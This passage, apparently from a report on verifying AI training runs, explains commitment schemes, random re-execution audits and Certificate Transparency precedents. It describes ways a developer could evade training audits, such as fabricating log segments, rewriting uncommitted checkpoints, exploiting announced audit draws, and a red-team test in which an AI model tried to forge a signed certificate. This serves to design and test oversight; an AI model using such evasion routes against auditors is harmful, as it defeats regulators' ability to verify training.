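*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tests a scheme much like the daily Merkle roots in the 60-day example. The trainer first posts a full description of the planned run to a shared ledger. It divides the run into 50-step segments and records each segment's starting checkpoint, batches and final weights. After every epoch (one full pass through the training data), it combines that epoch's records into a Merkle tree and posts the root. A verifier picks ten segments at random, checks them against the posted roots and re-runs them. A large language model may see most of its text only once, so its developer would have to post roots at fixed intervals, such as daily, instead of after each epoch.

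The main experiment consisted of 1,620 training runs on models with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some models classified particle-physics data, some classified images as cats or dogs, and some compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. The trainer was honest in a quarter of the runs. In the others, the trainer flipped the signs of some gradients, corrupted some of the training data or fabricated part of the run.

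To fabricate a run, the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the log by repeating the statistics from its last genuine epoch with a little random noise. For every step it had skipped, it committed its last genuine checkpoint. A developer with real logs from other runs might do something close to this.

Nguyen and colleagues first tried to detect the fabricated runs from their statistics alone. They recorded at least 14 numbers at every step, including the loss, the gradient size and the size of the weight change, and gave them to three kinds of anomaly detector. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, the detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An auditor that opened only the committed metrics would therefore have little chance of noticing a careful forgery, which is a strong reason to commit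 to checkpoints as well.

The statistics were better at exposing sabotage that changed every step. If a trainer flips the signs of a share f of the gradient values, their average shrinks to (1 − 2f) times its original size. One of the statistics depends on the square of this average, so flipping 30% of the signs cuts it to 16% of its value in an honest run. But the trainer supplies these numbers itself and could copy them from an honest run.

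Re-executing ten segments worked much better. The verifier rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, because such tampering affects every segment. Its success with fabricated runs depended on how much the trainer had fabricated:

| Share of the run fabricated | Fabricated runs accepted | Predicted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | None | 0.1% |

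The ranges cover the three types of model. To set the tolerance, the verifier repeated segments of its own training run and multiplied the largest error by ten. For the models that classified cats and dogs, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The verifier rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of these models, mostly because of hardware noise, but accepted every honest run of the other two types. If a few in every hundred honest runs fail, a regulator could not punish a developer over one failed segment.

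The complete procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, because the verifier also trained a full reference model. That would be impractical for a frontier model. Re-executing the ten segments alone caught almost everything that the full procedure caught, and took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier still needed the reference model to set the tolerance. In a long run, an auditor could instead set the tolerance using the steps that the developer repeats after hardware failures.

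### How many segments to check

The predicted maximum follows from the same sampling formula as the 29 checks in the 60-day example. If a share s of the segments is false and a false segment always fails re-execution, the run passes only if all k draws land on genuine segments, so

Pr(pass) ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

The true probability is slightly lower because the auditor does not draw the same segment twice, so each genuine segment it draws leaves fewer genuine ones among those remaining.

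In the 60-day example, 60 of the 600 stretches between checkpoints are false. Ten checks would catch the developer only 65% of the time, compared with 95% for 29 checks.

The cat and dog models did worse than predicted. Of the 45 runs with a tenth fabricated, 22 (49%) passed when Nguyen and colleagues applied only the re-execution test. In 21 of those, the ten draws had missed the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier had drawn the segment in which training stopped, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, and the error was 0.58, just below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. This shows that with a loose tolerance, a developer could hide a short violation inside a mostly genuine segment.

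The formula also assumes that the developer doesn't learn which stretches were drawn until it has committed to the whole run. Suppose the auditor plans ten checks and announces after each day which of that day's stretches it will re-execute. Once the auditor has announced the tenth check, the developer knows that the auditor won't check the rest of the run. In a 60-day run, this would happen on average about five and a half days before the end, which is almost enough time for the six days of secret reinforcement learning.

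Keeping the draws secret requires more storage, because the developer has to keep every checkpoint until it learns which segments were drawn. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that revealing one day's draws doesn't help the developer predict the next day's. For an average of 29 checks, the auditor would select each of the 600 segments with a probability of 4.8%. The chance of missing all 60 false segments would be 0.952⁶⁰, or about 5%, and the developer could delete most of its checkpoints daily.

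Nguyen and colleagues did not implement the ledger. In their experiments, the computer drew the segments at the start of each run, and no commitment went to an outside party. This does not affect their results, because the simulated cheats did not use the draws, but it means they tested the re-execution and not the whole system. They also tried only one method of fabrication and no forgeries designed to pass re-execution. As written, the protocol does not require the segments to form one continuous run, so a trainer could commit to an honest run and hand over a different model. The verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment ends with the weights that begin the next, and that the last one ends with the finished model.

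Random checks are poor at finding a small violation. If only one of the 600 stretches is false, 29 checks have a 4.8% chance of finding it. That may be acceptable for a rule about the total amount of reinforcement learning, but not for a rule against training on a particular dangerous dataset, because such training might take only a few hundred steps.

### Checks on the developer's own machine

Liu and Sharma check training while it happens. A program on the trainer's machine records every update, immediately repeats about 1% of them and adds the results to a signed chain of records, which they call a certificate. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, where it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

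For each update, the program commits to the batch of data and to the weights and optimizer state before and after. It then hashes these values to produce a random-looking number, which determines whether it will repeat the update. The trainer has to commit to the result before it learns whether the update will be checked, so it cannot cheat only on the unchecked updates.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the program first reduces them to a much smaller set of numbers called a sketch. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5, and the sketch is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, or 5.8. Changing only one weight changes the sketch, so a cheat who wanted to keep it at 5.8 would have to change both, for example to 7 and 2. A real sketch contains many such sums, so a change that leaves them all the same has to affect many weights at once. This makes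 the change easier to find when the program repeats an update and compares individual weights.

If the program works as intended, it would quickly catch the developer in the 60-day example. It has a 1% chance of repeating each undeclared reinforcement-learning step, so the developer's chance of getting through 300 steps undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 10,000 steps a day, 300 steps take 43 minutes. The system is expensive, though. Adding 19% to the cost of a $46 million run would come to $8.7 million, about four times the cost of re-executing 29 stretches afterwards.

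The main weakness is that the program runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can alter the training script, data, memory and storage. They put the signing keys inside an obfuscated virtual machine, which is software designed to make it hard for its user to work out how it operates or extract its secrets. In their security argument, they assume the trainer cannot copy, modify or imitate this software. The checking code also has to share a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection against interference there as "best-effort".

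Liu and Sharma tested the protection by giving the software to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asking it to produce a false certificate that would pass. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional audit and do not claim that the protection is complete. A large AI company could assign skilled engineers and stronger models to the problem for months. If the company extracted the keys, it could sign a convincing record of 600,000 supervised steps that never took place. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of obfuscation, but their timings are for the obfuscated one.

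By default, the software streams the certificate to a public website during the run. The website checks the signatures and the links between records as they arrive, but does not repeat any training. Because the website has its own dated copy, a trainer that later steals the keys cannot rewrite the earlier part. But Liu and Sharma note that a trainer could save the certificate on a local disk instead. An outsider would then have no independent evidence of when the trainer created it, and the whole certificate would be only as trustworthy as the protected software.

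The stream contains too much information for a commercial developer to share. It includes hashes of every short passage of training text, which the website compares with known collections of documents to identify the data. The developer could keep the certificate private and send a recipient only the hash of its latest record each day. Because the records form a chain, that hash would cover every record up to that point, but it would not show whether anyone had tampered with the protected software.

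### Committing only after training

Under *OVIG*, the scheme for outsourced training, the provider commits to its checkpoints only after training ends. Before training starts, the customer publishes the starting weights, the dataset, the order of the data, the seeds and the settings. The provider trains as specified, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and then posts one Merkle root for all of them.

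Fixing the plan beforehand prevents many forgeries, but a dishonest provider that commits its record only at the end has time to alter it. Suppose the developer in the 60-day example has published such a plan but sends no daily roots. On day 40, its lawyers notice the undeclared reinforcement learning. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint of day 30 and trains for 60,000 steps on the batches in the plan, which costs about $4.6 million. It then replaces the real checkpoints from days 31 to 36 in its record with the new ones.

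The only false stretch left in the record is the first one of day 37, where the record jumps from the new checkpoints back to the real run. An auditor making 29 random checks would have a 4.8% chance of finding it. With daily roots, the developer would already have committed to the weights that reinforcement learning produced, so all 60 false stretches would remain in the record and the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The repaired record might still show an unusually large jump in the weights on day 37, as in the joined runs that Choi and colleagues tested.

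OVIG's main contribution is a better way of setting the tolerance. The auditor re-executes an interval, then computes the gradient for the same batch of data at its own final weights and at the provider's. It compares the whole distribution of differences between the two gradients with the largest differences that honest training produced on ten types of GPU. This comparison is more likely to reveal a large change to a few values, which a single distance can hide.

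In one test, the provider secretly pushed a model towards chosen wrong answers, as strongly as it could without failing the audit. When the auditor compared only the distance between weights, longer intervals made cheating much easier. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attack never succeeded with one-step intervals, but it worked on 31% of the chosen answers at 400 steps and all of them at 2,000. When the auditor used the gradient comparison, the attack failed at every interval up to 2,000 steps. Each stretch of the 60-day run is 1,000 steps long, so comparing only distance might miss a small but deliberate change.

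Honest runs failed the check less than 0.5% of the time in the main calibration tests. When the auditor reused a tolerance from one dataset on another, the rate rose to as much as 1.1%. Checking 5% of the intervals with a five-member committee added 14.3% to the computation needed for a modelled million-step run. That figure comes from training a small part of Qwen3-4B, with about 25 million adjustable weights.

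OVIG also requires the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. For the same modelled job, the necessary deposit was about $493 if the committee checked 5% of the intervals and $2,436 if it checked 1%. A regulator would likewise need larger fines if it were less likely to catch violations. With a 5% chance of catching a violation, the fine would have to be at least 19 times the developer's gain to make cheating unprofitable on average.

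### Larger models and reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest models in SciCheck had about 800,000 times fewer parameters than the 400-billion-parameter model used to work out the costs of the 60-day run.

| Experiment | Largest model | When commitments leave the trainer | Who repeats the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | After each epoch, by design; not implemented | Outside verifier |
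| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Continuously, if the trainer streams the certificate | Program on the trainer's machine |
| *OVIG* | 4 billion parameters, most of them fixed | After training | Committee |

The sampling formula and hashing both work for a model of any size. It is unclear whether re-execution can still distinguish noise in an honest record from falsification when thousands of chips train a model together. DeepSeek's reproducible training suggests that noise may not be an obstacle, but DeepSeek built its system to help its own engineers find faults, and an outside auditor would still have to obtain the same result.

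The auditor also needs enough hardware. In the example, 1,000 steps take 2.4 hours on 16,000 chips, so re-executing 29 stretches would take a cluster of that size almost three days. With 160 chips and the same efficiency, it would take about 290 days, if the model and its optimizer state fitted in their memory at all. Splitting the work among fewer chips would also change the order of the additions and increase the noise. An auditor would probably have to use the developer's own cluster, and would then need a way to ensure that the developer did not interfere.

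None of the three experiments included reinforcement learning. This gap matters little for the 60-day example, where the developer has declared only supervised training. Another gap is that re-execution can test only the runs that a developer declares.

Repeating a training step in full is harder if the developer openly uses reinforcement learning, because the auditor has to make the model write the same answers, and one different word can change everything that follows. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites tests of a 7-billion-parameter model in which changes to the hardware and the batch size altered the length of its answers by thousands of tokens. Exact repetition is possible, however. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have worked with another project to make reinforcement-learning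 training fully reproducible.

Without that software, an auditor could take the committed answers as given, recompute their rewards and repeat only the weight update. That would test whether the recorded answers and rewards led to the next checkpoint. It would not prove that the model wrote the answers, although the auditor could check how likely the committed weights were to produce them.

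## The record of Certificate Transparency

Researchers invented all the cheats in those experiments, but Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has exposed real ones. In one case, though, the evidence was in the logs for 18 months before anyone reported it.

### Certificates issued in secret

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the bank's server presents a certificate, a file that links the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser has a list of accepted authorities, called a root store, and any of them can issue a certificate for any website. An impostor who has a false certificate for the bank and can intercept its customers' traffic can pose as the bank without triggering a warning.

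The bank used to have no reliable way to find out that such a certificate existed. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack led to the introduction of Certificate Transparency, which Google invented. Authorities now publish their certificates in logs that anyone can read. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the domain's owner can find it.

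### From submission to the browser

The procedure, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe it in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, usually goes as follows:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs, each run by an independent operator.
2. Each operator returns a signed certificate timestamp. This gives the date and promises that the certificate will appear in the log within a fixed period, the merge delay, which was traditionally 24 hours.
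3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. Each operator adds the certificate to the end of its log and signs a new Merkle root covering every entry so far. The signed root is called a signed tree head.
5. When someone visits the website, the browser checks that the certificate contains enough timestamps.
6. Monitors, which may be domain owners, researchers or companies, download the new entries and look for certificates that nobody should have issued.

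The browser's check gives authorities a strong reason to take part. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. In both cases, the timestamps must come from at least two operators. Chrome rejects any public certificate that doesn't meet these requirements, so certificates from an authority that skipped the logs wouldn't work in the world's most popular browser.

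A signed timestamp is only the operator's promise to add a certificate to the log, so anyone who has one can later ask the operator for an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that connects an entry to the root. In a log of two billion certificates, the proof contains at most 31 hashes. If the operator cannot produce it, the signed timestamp is evidence that the operator broke its promise. An auditor who opens one line of a training log checks the same kind of proof.

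### Proving that a log only grows

A log must be append-only, meaning the operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them. To check this, a monitor that has kept an old root requests a consistency proof, a list of hashes that connects the old root to the new one.

The toy function from earlier, which gives the last two digits of 7a + 3b, is enough to show how this works. Suppose a log had three entries yesterday, with leaf values 84, 91 and 76, and the operator added a fourth today, with value 45.

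| | First pair | Second pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | T(84, 91) = 61 | 76, with no partner yet | T(61, 76) = 55 |
| Today | T(84, 91) = 61 | T(76, 45) = 67 | T(61, 67) = 28 |

The operator gives the monitor the values 61, 76 and 45. The monitor combines 61 and 76 to get 55, which matches yesterday's root. It then combines 76 and 45 to get 67, and combines 61 and 67 to get 28, which matches today's root. Both calculations use the same 61 and 76, so the first three entries have not changed.

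If the operator had secretly changed the second leaf from 91 to 97, the first pair would give 79 and today's root would be 54. With a real hash function, the operator could not find any list of values that led to both 55 and 54. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof contains at most one hash more than the height of the tree, so a proof for a log of two billion entries needs at most 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

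A developer that links its daily commitments into a chain gets the same protection more simply. To check that the value for day 60 follows from the value for day 1, an auditor needs the 59 roots added since, which total 1,888 bytes. Consistency proofs would become useful if one log held many developers' commitments, because they would let anyone check the log without downloading all of it.

### Split histories and witnesses

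A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log to help an impostor use a false certificate without the domain's owner finding out. It shows the victims a version that contains the certificate and shows the monitors one that doesn't. Both versions only grow, so the operator can give everyone valid proofs. In the toy example, the victims might hold the root 54 for a log of four entries while the monitors hold 28.

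If a victim and a monitor compared roots, they would have two conflicting statements, both signed by the operator. But most browsers never communicate with monitors. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not solve this problem and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

One solution is to have outsiders, called witnesses, sign the roots too. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last root it signed for each log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. An honest witness therefore signs only one of the two versions.

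Suppose there are 15 witnesses, and browsers and monitors accept a root only if at least ten of them have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator needs 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. In general, if N out of M signatures are required, the operator needs at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses. This assumes that browsers and monitors rely on the same witnesses. If they rely on separate groups, the operator can show each group a different version.

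Transparency.dev says its witness network has 15 devices, each kept by a volunteer custodian. But a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so users rely on one organisation's reputation. Witnesses also don't check whether the entries in a log are true or harmless.

Chrome requires timestamps from two operators, so one dishonest operator cannot hide a certificate alone. Two colluding operators still could, so Chrome also looks up certificates that browsers have encountered (Hardenize, *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy*). Google also checks in near real time whether logs are available, include the certificates they should and remain consistent (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). It may stop accepting a log that fails these checks.

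A public log of training commitments would need similar protection. In the 60-day example, a developer might persuade the log's operator to show a regulator false roots for days 31 to 36 and everyone else the true ones. Witnesses could prevent this without seeing any training records or knowing anything about AI. The evaluators working inside AI companies could act as witnesses for one another's lists.

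### WoSign's backdated certificates

The clearest case of backdating involved WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority. In the mid-2010s the industry was phasing out SHA-1, an ageing hash function, and authorities had agreed to issue no SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date. The issuing authority chose that date, so it could evade the check by dating a 2016 certificate to 2015. Some customers badly wanted SHA-1 certificates because their older equipment could not handle the replacement, SHA-256.

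Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated. Its account in *WoSign and StartCom* centres on 62 SHA-1 certificates with a start date of 20 December 2015, China time. Six of them contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. An authority must include these timestamps before it signs a certificate, so the certificate cannot be older than the timestamps inside it.

| Domain | Start date in the certificate (GMT) | Date of the log timestamp (GMT) |
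|---|---|---|
| yffsc.com | 19 December 2015 | 4 January 2016 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015 | 5 January 2016 |
| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015 | 18 January 2016 |
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |
| puxbao.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |
| modai.cc | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 |

The timestamps prove that WoSign backdated all six certificates, but they prove a missed deadline only for the first three. WoSign signed the other three after their timestamps of 31 December, possibly before midnight that day. Like the public random value in the 60-day run, the log timestamp sets an earliest possible date for the file that contains it.

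WoSign could have left the timestamps out, as it did with most of its certificates. It included them in these six because they were "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks the customer's legal identity. Chrome gave such certificates a special display only if they contained log timestamps. The timestamps WoSign included for this commercial benefit became the evidence against it.

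For the other 56 certificates, investigators had to rely on patterns. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes 939 SHA-1 certificates that WoSign made from the same template, almost all with start dates on Chinese working days. Of the 66 dated on a Sunday, four fell on an official working day, and the other 62 all fell on 20 December, which was not a working day. Staff normally issued such certificates during office hours, with a dip at lunchtime, but the times on these 62 were spread over all 24 hours. Many of them also nearly matched SHA-256 certificates that WoSign had issued for the same domains in 2016.

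WoSign at first denied most of this. It blamed the six provable cases on delays and a software bug, and said it had issued nearly all the others in 2015. Alkemade (2016), a security researcher who had found much of the evidence, conceded that he had no hard cryptographic proof that the remaining certificates had not existed in December, and feared that nothing could provide it.

He was right about the rules as they stood then. A missing timestamp proves nothing if the authority did not have to request one. If every authority had been required to log every certificate before using it, the absence of any log entry from 2015 would have settled the matter. Likewise, if commitments to training logs are optional, a developer that produces an uncommitted log a year later can say that it never sent the hash.

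Mozilla's most persuasive circumstantial evidence concerned Tyro, an Australian payments company whose SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, dated 20 December 2015, appeared in a log. The issuer was StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. Tyro had never used StartCom before, and StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade on the date in the certificate. The certificate also combined two of StartCom's formats in a way that Mozilla found in only one other certificate, also for Tyro.

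On 7 October 2016, WoSign admitted issuing 64 backdated certificates. Markham (2016), in *WoSign*, summarised the company's explanation, which was that it had sometimes used a special procedure deliberately and that bugs had sometimes triggered the procedure by accident. WoSign's chief executive, who had approved the Tyro certificates, was to lose his post.

Mozilla's investigation found 62 suspect certificates, while its list of issues gives the total as "probably 67". Mozilla thought WoSign had issued 60 of the 62 intentionally, because a researcher testing StartCom's software had obtained the other two. There is cryptographic proof that six certificates were backdated, about one in ten on either count, and proof that three broke the deadline.

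Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates that either authority issued with a start date after 21 October. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's problems. A week later, Whalley's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Chrome would also reject new certificates from both authorities.

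Mozilla's cut-off again depended on a date that WoSign could falsify. Mozilla knew this, and threatened to remove both authorities immediately and permanently if it found any more backdating. One of its proposed conditions for readmitting them was that every certificate include timestamps from at least one Google log and one other log that neither authority controlled.

WoSign was careless, and investigators could compare its false certificates with hundreds of its ordinary ones. An AI developer might leave fewer clues. In the SciCheck experiments, statistical tests could barely tell fabricated training logs from genuine ones, so a regulator should not count on finding an anomaly like the 62 certificates WoSign issued on a Sunday.

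### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificate Transparency worked much more slowly in a case involving Fina, a Croatian certificate authority. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Cloudflare had not requested any of them. Someone with one of the certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service to some of the millions of devices that use it.

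Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates while testing its own systems and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The risk was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not accept Fina's certificates by default, although Microsoft did. Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour and four more after three to six weeks. The other three remained valid until Cloudflare complained.

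All twelve were in public logs, where anyone could have found them. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to do so, since it operates logs of its own and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about unauthorised certificates. It gave three reasons for its failure:

- Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had not built good enough filters, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to check by hand.
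- Because the unfiltered alerts were so numerous, it had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

Outsiders were the first to notice the certificates. A post about them appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site, on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for disclosing security flaws, but staff misclassified both. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. The team replied 34 minutes later, and Fina had revoked the remaining certificates by the next morning.

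Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one". Browsers check for log timestamps, but most of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not, so Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them. According to DigiCert (2026), Chrome has since required authorities in its programme to start logging all their public certificates by 15 June 2026. This rule would not have applied to Fina, which is not in Chrome's root store.

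Checking that a log behaves correctly would not have helped either, because the logs included Fina's certificates and nobody had altered the entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes such checks from searching the entries for signs of wrongdoing, and warns that people often do some of the checks and forget the rest. A regulator could make the same mistake with training logs by collecting 60 roots, confirming that they formed an unbroken chain, and never opening any of the records.

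### Faster and cheaper logs

The original design became expensive as the web grew. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in one day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's older logs at close to seven figures. Let's Encrypt kept the log entries in large databases, one of which failed during a test when it reached a 16-terabyte limit.

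Several important logs failed to add certificates within the promised 24 hours, and browsers can stop accepting a log for that. A long merge delay also lets an impostor use a false certificate for up to a day before monitors can see it.

Newer "static" logs solve both problems. The operator stores the tree as ordinary files that never change once they are full, which makes them easy to copy and serve. The operator also returns a timestamp only after giving the certificate a place in the log. Valsorda (2025), who designed the new system, reports in *The Tuscolo Static CT log* that his own log collects submissions for up to a second and then adds them as a batch. Its typical processing time was 41 milliseconds.

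Chrome began accepting timestamps from static logs in March 2025. DeBlasio (2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*) set the maximum merge delay at one minute. The limit is above zero because an operator could reserve a place for a certificate and publish it a moment later, and because copies take time to spread. At first, every certificate also needed a timestamp from one older log. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) proposed dropping this requirement, and it no longer appears in Chrome's policy. Let's Encrypt scheduled its older logs to stop accepting entries on 30 November 2025 and to shut down on 28 February 2026.

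Valsorda's log costs £7,760 ($10,350) a year. Hosting and support cost £6,000, and the rest is the price of one refurbished server spread over about three years. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) cautions that its own static logs may cost more. But Valsorda's server is much bigger than necessary. The log uses two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gigabytes of disk (Valsorda, *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats*, 2026).

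A log of training commitments would be far smaller than a Certificate Transparency log. The daily roots of a thousand 60-day runs would fit in less than two megabytes. Storage would cost almost nothing, and most of the budget would go to staff and reliable hosting. $10,000 is about 0.02% of the cost of a $46 million training run, and many developers could share one log.

Reliability matters more than size. Valsorda explains in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that an operator cannot restore a log from a backup, because it would lose entries for which it had already issued timestamps. A recipient of training commitments has the same problem. If its server fails on day 32 and it restores a copy from day 30, it loses the root for day 31. The developer could then send a different root for that day, unless somebody else had kept the original.

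Chrome's availability target for logs is 99%, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime in three months. A single long outage could make a developer miss a daily deadline through no fault of its own. Sending each root to two recipients, as certificate authorities do with certificates, would protect against lost roots and missed deadlines.

The next version of the system would make logging part of issuing a certificate. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, which Chrome is testing with Cloudflare. An authority puts a large batch of certificates into a public tree and signs only the root. Each website then presents an inclusion proof instead of a separately signed certificate, so a certificate outside the tree cannot work. Google plans to start issuing them publicly with existing log operators in early 2027 and to admit other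 authorities later that year.

### How training logs differ

Much of Certificate Transparency's machinery, including append-only trees, dated receipts and witnesses, would work for training logs with little change. But most of the conditions that made it effective on the web would be missing.

| | Web certificates | Training commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the log | Public certificates | Salted hashes of secret files |
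| People who can spot a false entry | Any domain owner, researcher or rival | An auditor to whom the developer opens the files |
| How they can tell it is false | The owner knows which certificates it ordered | Re-execution and other tests |
| Consequence of a missing entry | Browsers reject the certificate | Whatever the regulator decides |

The most important difference is that Certificate Transparency logs contain readable certificates, while a public list of training commitments would contain only salted hashes. Alkemade and Mozilla caught WoSign by reading its certificates and comparing their dates, and strangers caught Fina by searching for 1.1.1.1. Neither discovery would have been possible if the logs had held only salted hashes. An outsider could learn from a list of training commitments that a developer missed a day, but not that it trained on rewards instead of text.

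Domain owners can also easily recognise certificates they did not order, as Cloudflare did once it looked at Fina's. Nobody outside the developer knows what happened at step 305,000 of a training run, so an auditor has to re-execute that stretch to find out. Employees who worked on the run might recognise a false record, but only if someone shows it to them.

A group of observers can be likely to catch a false entry even when each member would probably miss it. Suppose each observer has only a 10% chance of noticing the entry. With 20 independent observers, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With one auditor it is still 10%. Web certificates have serious monitors. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* reports that one of them, the company SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents. Training logs would have one auditor or perhaps a few, and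 Cloudflare's experience suggests that even a capable organisation with a strong interest in the answer can fail to look. A rule could reduce this risk by fixing in advance when the auditor must open records and how many, so that inspections happen even if no one is suspicious.

Browsers also enforce the rules automatically, and nothing similar exists for AI models. Chrome rejects a certificate without timestamps the first time someone opens the website. A trained model works equally well whether or not its developer committed to any logs, and the developer can use it internally without anyone's approval.

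A regulator could refuse to approve the release of a model whose final weights do not match the last commitment of a registered run, and cloud companies could refuse to host it. Either check would be quick, since it requires only a hash of the weights and the developer's list of commitments. However, the developer in the 60-day example could pass by committing a false log on time, just as WoSign's three provably late certificates passed the browsers' date check even though they contained timestamps from January.

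A strict gate would also make developers dependent on the recipient. In *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, Ristić (2025) calls it "terrifying" that authorities cannot issue certificates if too few logs are working, and notes that five organisations ran the logs holding most of the world's certificates. If a developer had to stop training whenever a recipient failed to acknowledge a root, each hour of delay would cost it $32,000, assuming 16,000 idle chips at $2 an hour each. A better rule would let training continue, accept a second recipient's acknowledgement of the root, and apply the gate only when the developer wants to release the model.

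## What reporting deadlines did to backdating in other fields

The Certificate Transparency cases show that dated records can expose backdating, but not how much backdating a deadline prevents. A change in American securities law provides better evidence on that. On 29 August 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring executives to report new stock options within two business days. Researchers have compared the options that companies granted before and after that date.

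### Why backdating an option paid

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Companies usually set this at the market price on the day of the grant, so the executive gains only if the price rises. *The Economic Impact of Backdating of Executive Stock Options* (Narayanan, Schipani and Seyhun, 2007) gives an example in which a board grants options on 15 April, when the share price is $40. The executive reports the grant date as 15 March, when the price was $30. The exercise price becomes $30, and each option starts with a hidden gain of $10.

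A company whose stock traded at $40 could lawfully grant options at $30 if it disclosed the discount. But it would have had to record the $10 difference as an expense and might have lost a tax deduction, both of which it could avoid by falsifying the grant date.

Executives also had plenty of time to choose a date. Many reports were not due until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, according to *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006). If that year ended in December, an executive who received options in January could wait more than a year to report them.

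### How share prices reveal false dates

An executive who chooses a grant date with hindsight will pick one when the share price was low, so the price will tend to fall before the stated date and rise after it. A single grant at a low point could be luck, but thousands of honest grants should not show this pattern.

Heron and Lie looked for backdating in grants to chief executives. They left out grants made on the anniversary of an earlier grant, because a company that keeps to a fixed date cannot choose a better date later. They also subtracted the price changes that a standard model predicted from movements in the wider market.

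Between January 2000 and August 2002, shares in large companies fell 5.6% in the 30 trading days up to the grant and rose 3.7% in the next 30, both relative to the prediction. From August 2002 to November 2004, the fall and the rise were each about 1%.

They then divided more than 3,700 grants from the later period, including those at smaller companies, by how long the executive took to report them.

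| Trading days from stated grant date to report | Grants | Price change up to the grant | Price change after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| 2 | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| 3 | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than 3 | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The changes in the top row are too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern disappeared for executives who reported within a day, and it was stronger the longer others took to report.

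### How many grants had false dates

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, turned the price pattern into an estimate of how common manipulation was. For each grant, they compared the share's return in the 20 trading days after the stated date with its return in the 20 days before. They assumed that the later return is always higher if someone has manipulated the date, and is higher half the time if nobody has. If p is the share of grants with manipulated dates and q is the share with a lower return afterwards, then

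q = ½(1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

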